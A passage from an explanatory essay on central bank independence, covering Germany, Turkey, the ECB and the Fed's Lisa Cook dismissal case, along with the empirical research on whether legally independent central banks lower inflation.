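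A government can also put pressure on a central bank through the bank's budget. Adrian Orr, the governor of New Zealand's central bank, resigned in March 2025 after a disagreement over its funding, though the law on monetary policy had not changed.

Germany's Bundesbank became the model of an independent central bank when its independence was set out only in an ordinary law. Section 12 of the Bundesbank Act of 1957 freed it from government instructions. The constitution required a federal bank to exist but did not mention independence until 1992, when parliament amended it to prepare for the euro. Before then, most lawyers therefore thought a simple majority in the Bundestag, the lower house, could end the bank's independence.

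The Bundesbank's strongest protection was public opinion. Hyperinflation had wiped out Germans' savings in 1923, and the currency reform of 1948 wiped out most of them again. In a speech to industrialists in Cologne in May 1956, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer attacked the Bundesbank's predecessor for raising interest rates. Newspapers sided with the bank, and a year later Adenauer's own majority passed the law that protected the Bundesbank. In 1997 Finance Minister Theo Waigel wanted to revalue the Bundesbank's gold and use the paper profit to help Germany qualify for the euro. The bank objected publicly, most of the public took its side, and within about a week Waigel gave up using the money that year.

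The Bundesbank lost a larger dispute in 1990. It had recommended exchanging East German marks for West German ones at two to one, but Chancellor Helmut Kohl's government chose one to one for wages and for savings up to a limit. The law gave this decision to the government, East Germans wanted the better rate, and Kohl won the election that December. The Bundesbank's president, Karl Otto Pöhl, resigned the following year. Public support had helped the bank defend its existing powers against ministers whose plans were unpopular, but in this dispute the government had both the legal power and the voters' support.

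### A treaty that every state must agree to change

The European Central Bank's independence is much harder to repeal. The European Union's treaties forbid the bank and member states' national central banks to take instructions from any government. Each of the 27 countries would have to ratify any change under its own constitution, so even a small one could block it.

National governments still have some influence through appointments. They appoint the governors of the euro area's national central banks, who sit on the council that sets the area's interest rates. The European Central Bank's statute allows a government to dismiss a governor only for serious misconduct or if the governor can no longer do the job, and the governor can appeal to the European Union's Court of Justice.

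Latvia tested this rule in February 2018, when its anti-corruption office arrested the governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, on suspicion of bribery and barred him from his post. He and the European Central Bank both challenged the ban at the Court of Justice, which annulled it a year later because Latvia had not produced enough evidence. A Latvian court convicted him of bribery in 2023, and he appealed. If that conviction is right, the rule put a corrupt official back in office. Without the rule, a government could remove a governor by accusing him and not have to prove anything until later.

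### Turkey's three dismissals

Turkey passed a law in 2001 that let its central bank choose its own instruments and gave the governor a five-year term. In July 2018 the country moved to a presidential system, and parliament authorised the government to adapt old laws by decree. One of these decrees removed the guarantee of a five-year term without requiring a vote on the central bank itself.

Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, believed that high interest rates cause inflation, the opposite of what most economists think. He dismissed the central bank governor, Murat Çetinkaya, in July 2019 after complaining that Çetinkaya would not cut rates. He dismissed the next governor, Murat Uysal, in November 2020. Uysal's successor, Naci Ağbal, raised the main interest rate to 19 per cent in March 2021, and Erdoğan dismissed him two days later. The next governor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, cut rates while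 inflation was rising.

| Month | Event | Central bank's interest rate | Official inflation over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Çetinkaya dismissed | 24% | 16.7% |
| November 2020 | Uysal dismissed | 10.25% | 14.0% |
| March 2021 | Ağbal dismissed | 19% | 16.2% |
| December 2021 | After four months of cuts | 14% | 36.1% |
| October 2022 | Inflation peaks | 10.5% | 85.5% |

Energy prices rose everywhere in 2022, but inflation in the euro area peaked at 10.6 per cent. An independent group of Turkish economists put Turkey's peak at more than twice the official figure.

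Foreign investors punished Erdoğan for dismissing Ağbal, and the lira fell by as much as 15 per cent when markets opened. But Turkish banks could not refuse to lend to the government. In 2022 regulators made them hold more government bonds, and by the autumn the government could borrow for ten years at around 10 per cent while inflation was above 80 per cent. Wage earners and savers bore much of the cost.

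After winning re-election in May 2023, Erdoğan appointed officials who raised the interest rate from 8.5 to 50 per cent by March 2024. Inflation had fallen to about 31 per cent by the end of 2025. In 2024, long after the three governors had gone, Turkey's Constitutional Court annulled parts of the 2018 decree that concerned the central bank, ruling that such changes needed an act of parliament.

### How American law protects the Federal Reserve

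The Federal Reserve, or Fed, has seven governors, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Their 14-year terms end at different times, and the president may remove them only "for cause". They set interest rates with the heads of five of the regional Federal Reserve Banks, which commercial banks own. The Fed also sets its own budget, so Congress can't pressure it through funding the way New Zealand's government could pressure its central bank.

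Congress created the Fed by ordinary law in 1913 and could abolish it the same way. American politicians have ended a central bank before. Chief Justice John Roberts recounts in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that Congress let the charter of the First Bank of the United States expire in 1811, then chartered a Second Bank five years later. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to extend the Second Bank's charter. He easily won re-election, and the bank lost its national role.

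Roberts attributes the financial panics of 1837, 1857, 1873, 1893 and 1907 in large part to Jackson's campaign against the Second Bank, though economic historians also point to causes abroad for the panic of 1837. Jackson only had to block a renewal, because the Second Bank's charter ran for a fixed period. Congress made the Federal Reserve Banks' charters permanent in 1927, so a modern opponent would have to get a new law through both houses to end them.

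Legal protection did not always make the Fed resist political pressure. Many economists, the Associated Press recalls, blame Arthur Burns, its chairman in the early 1970s, for giving in when President Richard Nixon pressed him to keep interest rates low before the 1972 election, which Nixon did without needing to dismiss anybody.

### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

In August 2025 President Donald Trump wanted much lower interest rates. He had appointed two of the Federal Reserve's sitting governors and nominated a third to fill a vacancy. One more seat would give his appointees a majority of the board. That majority would not control interest rates, because the heads of the regional banks also vote on them, but the board has a say in who those heads are.

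On 20 August William Pulte, whom Trump had appointed to run the Federal Housing Finance Agency, published a letter accusing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of mortgage fraud. Within half an hour Trump posted that she must resign, and five days later he declared that he had fired her. President Joe Biden had appointed Cook, and her term ran until 2038. No president had tried to fire a Fed governor before.

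Pulte alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, Cook had described homes in both Michigan and Georgia as her main residence, which can make a loan cheaper. Her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, replied that the Georgia entry was an isolated note. She had called the Georgia flat a vacation home in an earlier application to the same lender, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump moves ahead with effort to fire Fed governor* (2026). No court has yet decided whether she did anything wrong.

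Cook sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge, Jia Cobb, ordered that she stay in office while the case continued. An appeals court refused to suspend the order, so the government asked the Supreme Court to do so. The Court heard the case in January 2026 and left Cook in her post while it considered the request.

### The Supreme Court's interim ruling

On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for Cook by five votes to four. Roberts wrote the opinion, and Brett Kavanaugh and the three liberal justices joined it. Roberts thought that accepting any one of the government's three arguments would let a president dismiss governors more or less at will.

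Its lawyers argued that courts could not review a president's decision that he had cause. Under that argument, a president could dismiss a governor for any reason he described as cause.

They also argued that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability or fitness would be enough to justify dismissal. A president who disliked a governor's votes could then search her past for some misstep. Roberts pointed out that governors would know this and that it would weigh on them when they voted. The threat could therefore change policy without anyone being dismissed, much as the threat of an override changes what the central banker does in Lohmann's model.

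The government argued that a court could award a wrongly dismissed governor back pay but could not keep her in office during the lawsuit. Cook's case could take months or years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Under that rule, a president who expected to lose in court could still gain a replacement's votes in the meantime. Judge Cobb's order prevented this by keeping Cook in office during the lawsuit.

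The Court ruled on the narrower ground that when Congress gave governors a fixed term and allowed removal only for cause, it also gave them the right to know the charges and answer them before dismissal. The government suggested that Trump's social media post had been enough. Roberts replied that Cook needed at least some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so.

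He wrote that the government's position would change the system Congress had designed, and that any such change "must come from Congress, not the courts". This reasoning protects the Fed from a president acting alone, but not from Congress, which could pass a law letting presidents dismiss governors at will.

The Court was less divided over the Fed than the narrow vote suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) sets out the three dissents. Clarence Thomas thought Trump had shown sufficient cause, and that the Court should strike down the removal protection if it had to decide whether it was constitutional. Samuel Alito, joined by Neil Gorsuch, objected that the Court was settling hard questions on an undeveloped record. Amy Coney Barrett thought the Fed's constitutional status was outside the scope of the case because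 the government had not challenged it.

### The same day, other agencies lost their protection

The Court also decided *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Mueller (2026), in *Supreme Court says Trump can't fire Fed governor*, reports that the justices ruled against her six to three. They overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of such agencies from dismissal.

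Roberts wrote this opinion too, and his argument was about accountability. He cited James Madison, who argued in the first Congress that officials should depend on the president, and the president on the community. Officials whom the president can't remove break this chain, because voters can't punish anyone for what they do.

That argument applies to the Fed at least as strongly, since its governors affect more people than trade commissioners do. Roberts treated the Fed differently because he saw it as continuing the tradition of the First and Second Banks. He argued that the founders had kept those banks out of the president's control because they feared that even a suspicion of political manipulation would damage the banks' credit. Thomas replied that the early banks had no regulatory function and far less power than the Fed. Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings.

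The exception for the Fed is narrow. The majority said it was not suggesting that Congress could give the Fed further regulatory powers remote from monetary policy. The Congressional Research Service infers that other officials who want similar protection may have to point to a comparable institution from the founding era. Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the Fed's independence was "not as robust as it was" before the rulings, because it was now the only independent body left in Washington.

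### What the Court left open

Roberts did not define "cause", but he rejected the government's test as too lenient and Cook's as too strict. Her test covered only failures in office or ineligibility for it, and would probably have ended the case because the alleged fraud came before she joined the Fed. The Court asked for a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. Judges must consider whether the charge shows that the governor is unfit for office or the president merely wants someone more agreeable.

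A lower court still has to apply this test to the facts of Cook's mortgages, and Kavanaugh stressed that the ruling did not decide whether Trump could lawfully remove her. Roberts wrote in a footnote to his opinion that Judge Cobb's order does not stop the president "from trying again". Trump said the same day that he would act immediately.

### The inquiry into Jerome Powell

A senator protected the Fed when the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation into its chairman, Jerome Powell, in January 2026. The investigation concerned the renovation of the Fed's headquarters, but Powell said publicly that the real reason was interest rates.

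Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, responded by promising to oppose any Fed nominee until the matter was settled. He sat on the Senate Banking Committee, which had 13 Republicans and 11 Democrats, so he could produce a tie by voting with the Democrats. At the end of January Trump chose Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, to succeed Powell. The Straits Times' *Trump lashes out at Fed after Warsh backs rate hike* reports that the investigation nearly derailed Warsh's confirmation.

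The Justice Department later dropped the case, and the Senate confirmed Warsh on 13 May. Arnaud (2026), a reader writing in the Los Angeles Times's *Letters to the Editor*, credits Senator Tillis's threat with ending the case. The order of events fits that explanation, but the department may have dropped the case because it was weak. The threat would have worked by making Trump choose between the investigation and Warsh, his own candidate. Tillis risked little by making it, because he had already announced that he would not run for re-election.

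Powell stayed on as a governor when his term as chairman ended on 15 May, as the Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026) reports. A departing chairman usually leaves the board, so by staying Powell denied Trump another seat to fill.

### The Fed under Warsh

Warsh kept interest rates steady at first. In September 2026, with inflation at its highest for three years, he and his colleagues voted unanimously to raise them by a quarter of a percentage point, to between 3.75 and 4 per cent. Trump wrote that the rate should be 1 per cent or less, but said he still had confidence in Warsh. He also said he had telephoned Warsh before the meeting and told him he might as well vote with the board, which Trump called hostile.

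Warsh refused to discuss the call. When a reporter asked about Trump's threat to cut trade with some countries if the Fed raised rates, he answered that independence is "a two-way street" and that the Fed should leave trade policy to others. The Korea Times' *'In our lane'* (2026) quotes an economist, Pao-Lin Tien, who was not convinced that Warsh is fully independent. David Wessel of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought Warsh had handled the situation well.

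The rate rise is good evidence that Trump could not simply dictate policy through Warsh, the chairman he had picked. But Trump described the vote as one he had permitted, which makes it harder for lenders to tell whether Warsh would defy him on a closer vote. Trump's trade adviser, Peter Navarro, suggested that Warsh could have gone along with the increase while signalling that he preferred not to raise rates.

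Mint's *How Warsh raised rates without drawing Trump's ire* quotes a senior official saying that Warsh might face more scrutiny if the Fed raised rates again in October, just before the congressional elections. On 28 October the Fed voted ten to two to leave them unchanged. There is no sign that the official's warning caused the decision. In September, 16 of 18 policymakers expected at least one more increase by the end of the year, which could still come in December.

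Cook was one of the two who voted for an immediate interest rate increase in October, according to *Fed-Gouverneurin Lisa Cook* (2026), an article on a German investment website. On 20 November she called for further increases. If the attempt to dismiss her was meant to make her more cautious, it has not worked so far.

### The second attempt

In early August 2026 the White House wrote to Cook that Trump was considering removing her and gave her until 26 August to respond. The letter mostly repeated the previous year's allegations. In October Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" to hold a hearing and recommend whether there was cause to dismiss her. Roberts's opinion had mentioned a committee of the same name that President William Howard Taft had convened before removing two customs officials.

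The committee's members are Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, whom he appointed to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for Labor Secretary. The committee first planned to hold its closed hearing in early November but moved it to 14 December, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026).

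In mid-November Lowell wrote that Cook would not attend. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) quotes him calling the panel a façade for a decision already made. According to the German article, she would reconsider if the government replaced Hassett and changed the rules on sharing evidence.

The White House has said that the committee may draw adverse inferences if Cook does not attend. The government could also tell a court that she turned down her chance to respond, and the Supreme Court required only a modest chance, perhaps in writing. If she attends, however, she may lend authority to a procedure in which Trump's own appointees advise him on whether he has proved his case.

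If Trump dismisses her again, she can return to court under the rules Roberts set. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen put the chance that Trump can remove her at about 25 per cent. In late November 2026, fifteen months after Trump announced that he had fired her, her original lawsuit was unresolved and she was still voting on interest rates.

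## Did independence make low inflation credible?

The law that kept Lisa Cook in office makes Federal Reserve governors hard to dismiss. To test whether such laws also keep inflation down, economists have scored central bank laws for independence and compared the scores with inflation.

### Turning a law into a number

The best-known scoring system comes from Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*. They read the central bank laws of 72 countries from 1950 to 1989, scored 16 features of each law from 0 to 1, and took a weighted average.

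| Part of the law | Weight | What earns a high mark |
|---|---|---|
| The governor | 0.20 | A term of more than eight years, appointment by the bank's own board, no provision for dismissal |
| Who makes policy | 0.15 | The bank decides alone and has the last word in a dispute |
| Objectives | 0.15 | Price stability comes before the government's other aims |
| Lending to the government | 0.50 | The law forbids it or sets tight limits |

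Suppose a governor serves a five-year term (0.50), is appointed by the cabinet (0.25), can be dismissed only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.83) and may not hold another government post (1.00). These scores average 0.645, which adds 0.13 to the bank's total. If ministers could end the term whenever they liked, the score for term length would fall to zero, but the total would fall by only 0.025. Turkey's 2018 decree made roughly that change, so a small change in the total can matter a great deal.

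For the 1980s the scores look like this. (The inflation figures for New Zealand, Peru and Argentina are converted from the logarithms that Cukierman and colleagues used.)

| Country | Legal score | Average yearly inflation |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 3% |
| Switzerland | 0.64 | 3% |
| United States | 0.48 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 0.27 | 7% |
| New Zealand | 0.24 | 13% |
| Japan | 0.18 | 3% |
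| Peru | 0.43 | about 190% |
| Argentina | 0.40 | about 320% |
| Morocco | 0.14 | 7% |

Among industrial countries, higher scores for legal central bank independence went with lower inflation, though Japan was a clear exception. Among developing countries, the two were unrelated. The median score was almost the same in both groups, so developing countries' laws weren't weaker on paper.

To gauge how independent banks were in practice, Cukierman and colleagues therefore counted how often each country changed its governor. Argentine governors had four-year terms by law, but by tradition they offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and they lasted about 13 months on average. No industrial country changed governors more than once every five years on average, while more than half of the developing countries did. Developing countries that changed governors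 more often tended to have higher inflation.

Forder (2022) argues in *The fallacies of central bank independence* that the evidence is circular, because economists measured independence by statute where statutes gave the expected result and by turnover where they didn't, and so confirmed the hypothesis everywhere. The charge is a little unfair, because Cukierman and colleagues had a reason for using turnover: a governor who lasts less time than a government is easy to pressure. But turnover is still an awkward measure, because a government may sack a governor over high inflation, in which case the inflation causes the turnover.

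### A correlation that looked too good

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries. Where politicians controlled the central bank, inflation was higher and less stable. The paper found little sign that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates. SUERF's *Central bank independence and inflation* (2023), a policy note from a European network of central bankers and economists, describes the correlation between independence and low inflation from 1955 to 1988 as nearly perfect. Independence appeared to lower inflation without harming growth or employment, as the inflation game predicts if a bank removes the inflation bias without responding any worse to shocks.

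Sixteen countries is a small sample, and a third factor could account for the pattern. Adam Posen proposed that this factor was the financial sector's opposition to inflation. He estimated how effective that opposition was likely to be from four features of a country: whether its banks could combine ordinary banking with other financial business, whether the central bank stayed out of supervising them, whether the state was federal, and whether power was split among many parties. Countries that scored high on this measure had both more independent central banks and lower inflation. Once Posen controlled for it, legal independence explained none of the remaining differences in inflation. His measure is indirect, though, since a federal constitution shows only that bankers would have more places to lobby.

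*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Querubín and colleagues, 2008) reports Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron's finding that the link between legal independence and inflation did not hold once they controlled for economic factors such as openness to trade. A closed economy gains more from surprise inflation, because less of the extra spending goes abroad or pushes down the currency, so openness may affect a government's temptation to create it.

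The scores are also less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Gabriel Mangano compared two leading indexes on their nine shared criteria for the 17 countries both covered. The compilers had read the same laws, but they interpreted them in seriously different ways for about a third of the marks. In nearly 60 per cent of the countries, they disagreed about whether the central bank could buy government debt directly from the government.

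The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* notes that the index's rules on financing the government seem to drive some of the results. That fits Debelle and Fischer's finding that appointments and terms of office made no significant difference. If the financing rules do matter most, the early statistics are better evidence for forbidding a government to borrow from its central bank than for giving governors long terms.

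### What the surveys of studies found

Because studies disagreed, economists began to pool them. Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, analysed 59 studies and found clear publication bias, meaning that results showing an effect were more likely to be published. After correcting for this bias, they still found that independence affected inflation, and they concluded that the choice of index did not explain why studies differ. In another version of the paper, with the same title, the results for rich countries depend on both the index and the period. In that version, only control variables that combined independence with features of the labour market weakened the effect.

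*Central Bank Independence and Inflation in Transition Economies* (Iwasaki and Uegaki, 2015) pooled 282 estimates and found a negative relationship between independence and inflation both in formerly communist countries and elsewhere. *Central Bank Independence* (Berger, de Haan and Eijffinger) calls the relationship "quite robust". SUERF is more sceptical about the same literature, arguing that it is hard to find a significant effect in every group of countries and every period. *Central bank independence and inflation* (Mackiewicz-Łyziak), a study of 51 countries, also finds no stable general pattern, even among fairly similar countries.

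These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because an effect can be real on average and still be missing from many places and decades. Ed Balls and his co-authors added twenty years of data to Debelle and Fischer's comparison, and Debelle reports that the correlation with instrument independence held. SUERF cites the same research as evidence of a strong correlation in the 1970s and 1980s. By the 2000s inflation was low in nearly all rich countries, so independence had much less variation to explain.

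### The price of Bundesbank credibility

If unions believe a central bank, it should be able to lower inflation with little lost output. Debelle and Fischer tested this on West Germany's Bundesbank, whose reputation other central banks envied. They used the sacrifice ratio, which is the output lost during a disinflation, as a percentage of a year's output, divided by the fall in inflation in percentage points.

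| Disinflation | Output lost | Fall in inflation | Sacrifice ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1974–76 | 9.6% | 4.0 points | 2.4 |
| West Germany, 1973–77 | 11.2% | 4.2 points | 2.6 |
| United States, 1980–84 | 16.2% | 8.8 points | 1.8 |
| West Germany, 1981–86 | 21.2% | 6.0 points | 3.6 |

For each point by which inflation fell in the 1980s, West Germany lost almost twice as much output as the United States, where lenders had good reason to doubt the Federal Reserve. Across industrial countries since the 1960s, output losses in recessions were also larger where the central bank was more independent, and this relationship held when Debelle and Fischer controlled for initial inflation and features of the labour market.

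Part of the explanation may be that firms used to stable prices react more strongly to an unexpected fall in prices, taking it for a drop in demand for their own goods. But if the public believes the bank, the fall isn't unexpected, so this should matter little. Debelle and Fischer could not explain the puzzle. Their best guess was that financial markets trusted the Bundesbank but the labour market didn't, and that independent banks therefore have to keep proving their toughness "by being tough".

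West German inflation was lower than American inflation over the whole period, so the evidence doesn't show that independence failed to keep inflation low. But it suggests that the low inflation came more from a bank willing to cause recessions, like Rogoff's conservative banker, than from a public that believed the bank's promises, which is awkward for the theory. The political scientist Peter Hall gave at least as much credit to Germany's industry-wide wage bargaining, in which one large union set the pattern for others.

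### Where reform changed something

Comparisons between countries can't easily separate the effects of a law from those of the society that passed it. Acemoglu and colleagues instead compared each country before and after it reformed its central bank. Their data covered 52 countries from 1972 to 2005, most of them in the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), Latin America and Asia.

They expected the effect to depend on how tightly politics already constrained the government. In their model, a lobby that gains from inflation, such as firms living on cheap state credit, offers a politician money to allow it. The politician gives weight λ to citizens' welfare and 1 − λ to the money. Reform adds a cost, ρ, to each unit of inflation the politician allows. With the lobby's gain and the citizens' harm both set at 1, inflation is

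1 − (λ + ρ)/(1 − λ)

or zero if this is negative. Let 1 stand for 100 per cent inflation and ρ be 0.2. If the politician cares nothing for citizens (λ = 0), reform lowers inflation from 100 to 80 per cent, because the lobby simply pays a little more. At λ = 0.4, it lowers inflation from 33 per cent to zero. At λ = 0.5 inflation was zero already, and reform has nothing left to do.

To test this, they sorted countries by a standard measure of the limits on a head of government's power. They measured inflation as the share of money's value lost to a year's price rises, so inflation of 100 per cent counts as 0.5. This keeps a few hyperinflations from dominating the results.

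| Limits on the executive | Countries | Long-run effect of reform | Long-run effect, using only countries that reformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 8 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Medium | 25 | −0.13 | −0.20 |
| Strong | 19 | +0.01 | −0.06 |

A fall of 0.13 would take a country from 50 per cent inflation to about 26. Only the two estimates for medium countries are statistically distinguishable from zero, and the first only just. The gap between the medium and strong groups is well supported, but the gap between the medium and weak groups is not, and it shrinks when countries are sorted by the rule of law or by corruption instead. Contrary to the model, inflation before reform was also higher in the medium group than in the weak one.

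Zimbabwe is the extreme case of a central bank law that did not constrain the government. After the International Monetary Fund pressed for reform, a 1995 act gave the central bank its own budget and the single goal of controlling inflation. President Robert Mugabe later used the bank to pay his supporters, and hyperinflation followed.

A government that loses one policy tool may also use another in its place. In the 1970s Colombia's president Misael Pastrana could direct the central bank to give easy credit to favoured firms. By the mid-1990s the bank was independent, so President Ernesto Samper, seeking support during a scandal over drug money, relied on public sector pay rises and military spending instead, and the bank offset much of the inflationary effect. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the seesaw effect. In the medium group, government spending tended to rise after reform, though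 this result is less robust than the one for inflation.

They present all of this as correlation. Many countries reformed their central bank as part of a larger package, and inflation was already falling in several of them. Argentina fixed its currency to the dollar shortly before its reform, so nobody can tell how much of the fall in inflation came from making the central bank independent. Their sample also leaves out Africa and the former communist countries.

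Ana Carolina Garriga later scored the laws of 182 countries from 1970 to 2012, and Davide Romelli scored more features of the laws of 155 countries over a century. In estimates from these broader data, greater independence goes with inflation 1 to 6 percentage points lower in developing countries. The difference is larger in democracies but also appears elsewhere, which supports reform under weak constraints more than the 2008 results did. Crowdfund Insider's *ECB Official Argues For Central Bank Independence* reports a similar conclusion from an analysis of reforms in 155 countries, though the European Central Bank is not a neutral source.

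### Why so many countries reformed at once

Acemoglu and colleagues left time inconsistency out of their model of the lobby and the politician because they think most high inflation comes from governments that can't pay for their spending by taxing or borrowing. Forder goes further and argues that the theory of credibility never supported independence. Kydland and Prescott, and Barro and Gordon after them, described a problem facing "the policymaker", so giving the job to another policymaker does not solve it. They clearly had the Federal Reserve in mind, and it was already independent.

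Forder argues that the wave of reforms in the 1990s had more to do with politics. The European Union was creating a single currency and had no democratic body able to oversee it, and Germans would not give up the mark without a bank like the Bundesbank. New states in eastern Europe needed institutions quickly, and an independent central bank had come to be seen as modern. He also argues that the 1970s did not show that only independent banks can beat inflation, since Margaret Thatcher's government controlled British inflation without one.

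Forder is persuasive about the politics, but a reform can work even if people adopted it for the wrong reasons. His history also helps answer the strongest objection to the early correlations between independence and low inflation, which is that countries that hate inflation choose independent banks. A country that made its bank independent to join the euro, or to look modern, is a fairer test. The euro cases are still not a fair test, because those countries also had to bring inflation down to qualify.

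### A surprise in London

The clearest evidence comes from the bond market on 6 May 1997, when the British government announced, five days after a general election, that the Bank of England would set interest rates. Almost no one expected the announcement, so lenders had no time to adjust beforehand. The law making the change took another year.

Britain sells both ordinary government bonds and index-linked ones, whose payments rise with prices. The difference between their yields is roughly the inflation that lenders expect, plus a premium for the risk of being wrong. The economist Mark Spiegel used this difference to study the announcement of the Bank of England's independence and found that expected inflation fell, by a few tenths of a percentage point on long bonds. The Chancellor, Gordon Brown, also raised interest rates by a quarter of a point that day, which may explain a little of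 the fall, but one small increase shouldn't much affect the inflation people expect ten years later.

A few tenths of a point is small next to the 4 per cent bias in the textbook example. But Britain had targeted inflation since 1992 and inflation was already low, so this is how much lenders thought independence added to an arrangement that was already working.

Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson found that before the Bank of England became independent in 1997, ordinary economic news, such as a surprising figure for output or prices, moved the inflation rate that lenders expected about a decade ahead. After independence it no longer did. In the United States, which had an independent central bank but no official inflation target, such news kept moving long-run expectations. Lenders seem to have wanted to know the central bank's target as well as whether ministers could interfere.

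Debelle cites later evidence from Britain, where inflation stayed above target for about two years from mid-2010, yet wages grew slowly and inflation expectations hardly moved. He thinks that in earlier decades expectations would very likely have risen along with inflation. He was deputy governor of Australia's central bank when he made this argument, but he acknowledges that his favourable assessment of independence in advanced economies rests mostly on assertion, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Cheap Chinese goods helped to hold inflation down in the same years, and China kept its own inflation low without an independent central bank.

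### Pressure that leaves the law unchanged

The Federal Reserve scores almost the same on an index of legal independence under Richard Nixon as under Bill Clinton. The economist Thomas Drechsel used archival records to count personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Nixon had about 160, and Clinton had six in eight years.

Presidents and Fed officials can meet for innocent reasons, such as a banking crisis. To isolate political pressure, Drechsel used the episode where historians are surest it occurred, Nixon's campaign to influence Fed chair Arthur Burns before the 1972 election, and estimated how the economy behaves after similar shocks. Pressure half as strong as Nixon's, sustained for six months, eventually raises the price level by about 8 per cent, with no gain in output. This is almost exactly what the inflation game predicts, though the result depends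 heavily on how well one episode represents others.

Carola Binder searched commercial analysts' country briefings for reports of political pressure on 118 central banks between 2010 and 2018. At any one time, about one bank in ten was under pressure, nearly always to loosen policy, and some of these banks had strong legal protection. Pressure was associated with higher and more persistent inflation. The briefings probably miss cases in which a governor gives way before anyone outside the bank notices.

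### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Independence protects a central bank from the temptation to inflate, but it doesn't prevent forecasting errors. After the pandemic, prices rose fast in countries with some of the world's most independent central banks, and American inflation peaked at 9.1 per cent in June 2022. Forder gives central banks a good share of the blame. The Federal Reserve created money on a large scale, as it had in 2008, although the economy had been short of cash then and was now short of workers and goods. Forder points out that it is hard to blame politicians for this, because Ben Bernanke, the Fed's former chairman, describes the response as the bank's own "2008 playbook".

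The fall in inflation looks like better evidence for credibility. Between June 2022 and June 2023 American inflation fell from about 9 per cent to 3 per cent, while unemployment stayed below 4 per cent and there was no recession like the one under Volcker. Throughout the episode, bond prices implied that lenders expected inflation to be back near its target within a few years. If unions and firms expected the same, they had less reason to build 9 per cent into next year's wages and prices. But supply chains were recovering and energy prices were falling in the same months, and inflation caused by shortages would have eased anyway. Economists still disagree about how much each factor contributed.

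### What lenders made of the threats to the Fed

Francesco Bianchi and colleagues studied Donald Trump's first-term tweets demanding lower interest rates. They compared the prices of contracts that pay according to the Fed's future rate just before and just after each tweet. On average, the expected rate fell. Traders evidently thought there was some chance that the Fed would give way, despite the legal protection of governors' terms.

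On 16 July 2025 news spread that Trump was about to dismiss Jerome Powell. Within an hour the interest rate on 30-year government bonds rose by about a tenth of a percentage point and the dollar fell by about 1 per cent. Both moves mostly reversed when Trump said he was highly unlikely to do so. When he announced in August that he had fired Lisa Cook, long-term rates moved much less.

Small movements in bond yields are hard to interpret because yields reflect both how bad lenders think an outcome would be and how likely they think it is. If lenders thought a Fed under the president's control would mean 2 points more inflation, but saw a 5 per cent chance of that happening, they would ask for only a tenth of a point more interest. So calm markets in August 2025 don't show that lenders thought independence unimportant. Lenders may have expected the courts to protect Cook, or thought that losing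 her seat would change little.

### Statute, support and conduct

Laws making central banks independent deserve some of the credit for low inflation. The best evidence is the 1997 announcement of Bank of England independence, because nothing about British society changed that week. The law's effect was modest in Britain and probably larger in countries like Colombia, where politicians were accountable to some people but too few. Among legal provisions, the evidence is strongest for rules against lending to the government.

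A central bank independence law has force only if it has social and political support, which Zimbabwe's law lacked. A strong law isn't always necessary, since Japan had low inflation in the 1980s with one of the weakest in the industrial world. The evidence doesn't show whether the support that matters comes from bankers, as Posen thought, from savers, or from parties that distrust one another, because countries with one of these often have the others.

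When the law and the country stay the same, as they did for the Fed under Burns and then Volcker, the remaining differences come from conduct. Bernanke thinks Volcker had more independence than his immediate predecessors because Presidents Carter and Reagan supported him. Forder emphasizes this point because it makes independence depend on the president's goodwill, which can't be learned from the statute. Volcker's willingness to persist through a recession also mattered. No regression can determine how much credit belongs to him and how much to the presidents who tolerated him.

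## Why do democracies accept unelected central bankers?

Paul Volcker's Federal Reserve helped put millions of Americans out of work to bring inflation down, and no voter could remove him for it. In the inflation game, this protection is useful, and it would be most useful if the law granting it could never be repealed. Yet few people in a democracy would accept a central bank on those terms. The power to repeal that law weakens the bank's commitment, but it is also a main reason people see the bank as legitimate, meaning they accept its right to decide even when they dislike the decision.

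### A decision that hurts some people

Suppose inflation is 6 per cent and the central bank's target is 3. If the bank does nothing, inflation stays at 6. If it raises interest rates by 2 percentage points, inflation falls to 3 per cent and unemployment rises from 4 to 5 per cent. The figures below assume that commercial banks pass the whole rise on to borrowers and savers.

| | If the bank raises rates | If the bank does nothing |
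|---|---|---|
| Someone who owes 400,000 | Pays 8,000 a year more in interest | Inflation takes an extra 12,000 a year off the real value of the debt |
| Someone with savings of 100,000 | Earns 2,000 a year more in interest | The savings lose an extra 3,000 a year in buying power |
| One worker in a hundred | Loses a job | Keeps it |

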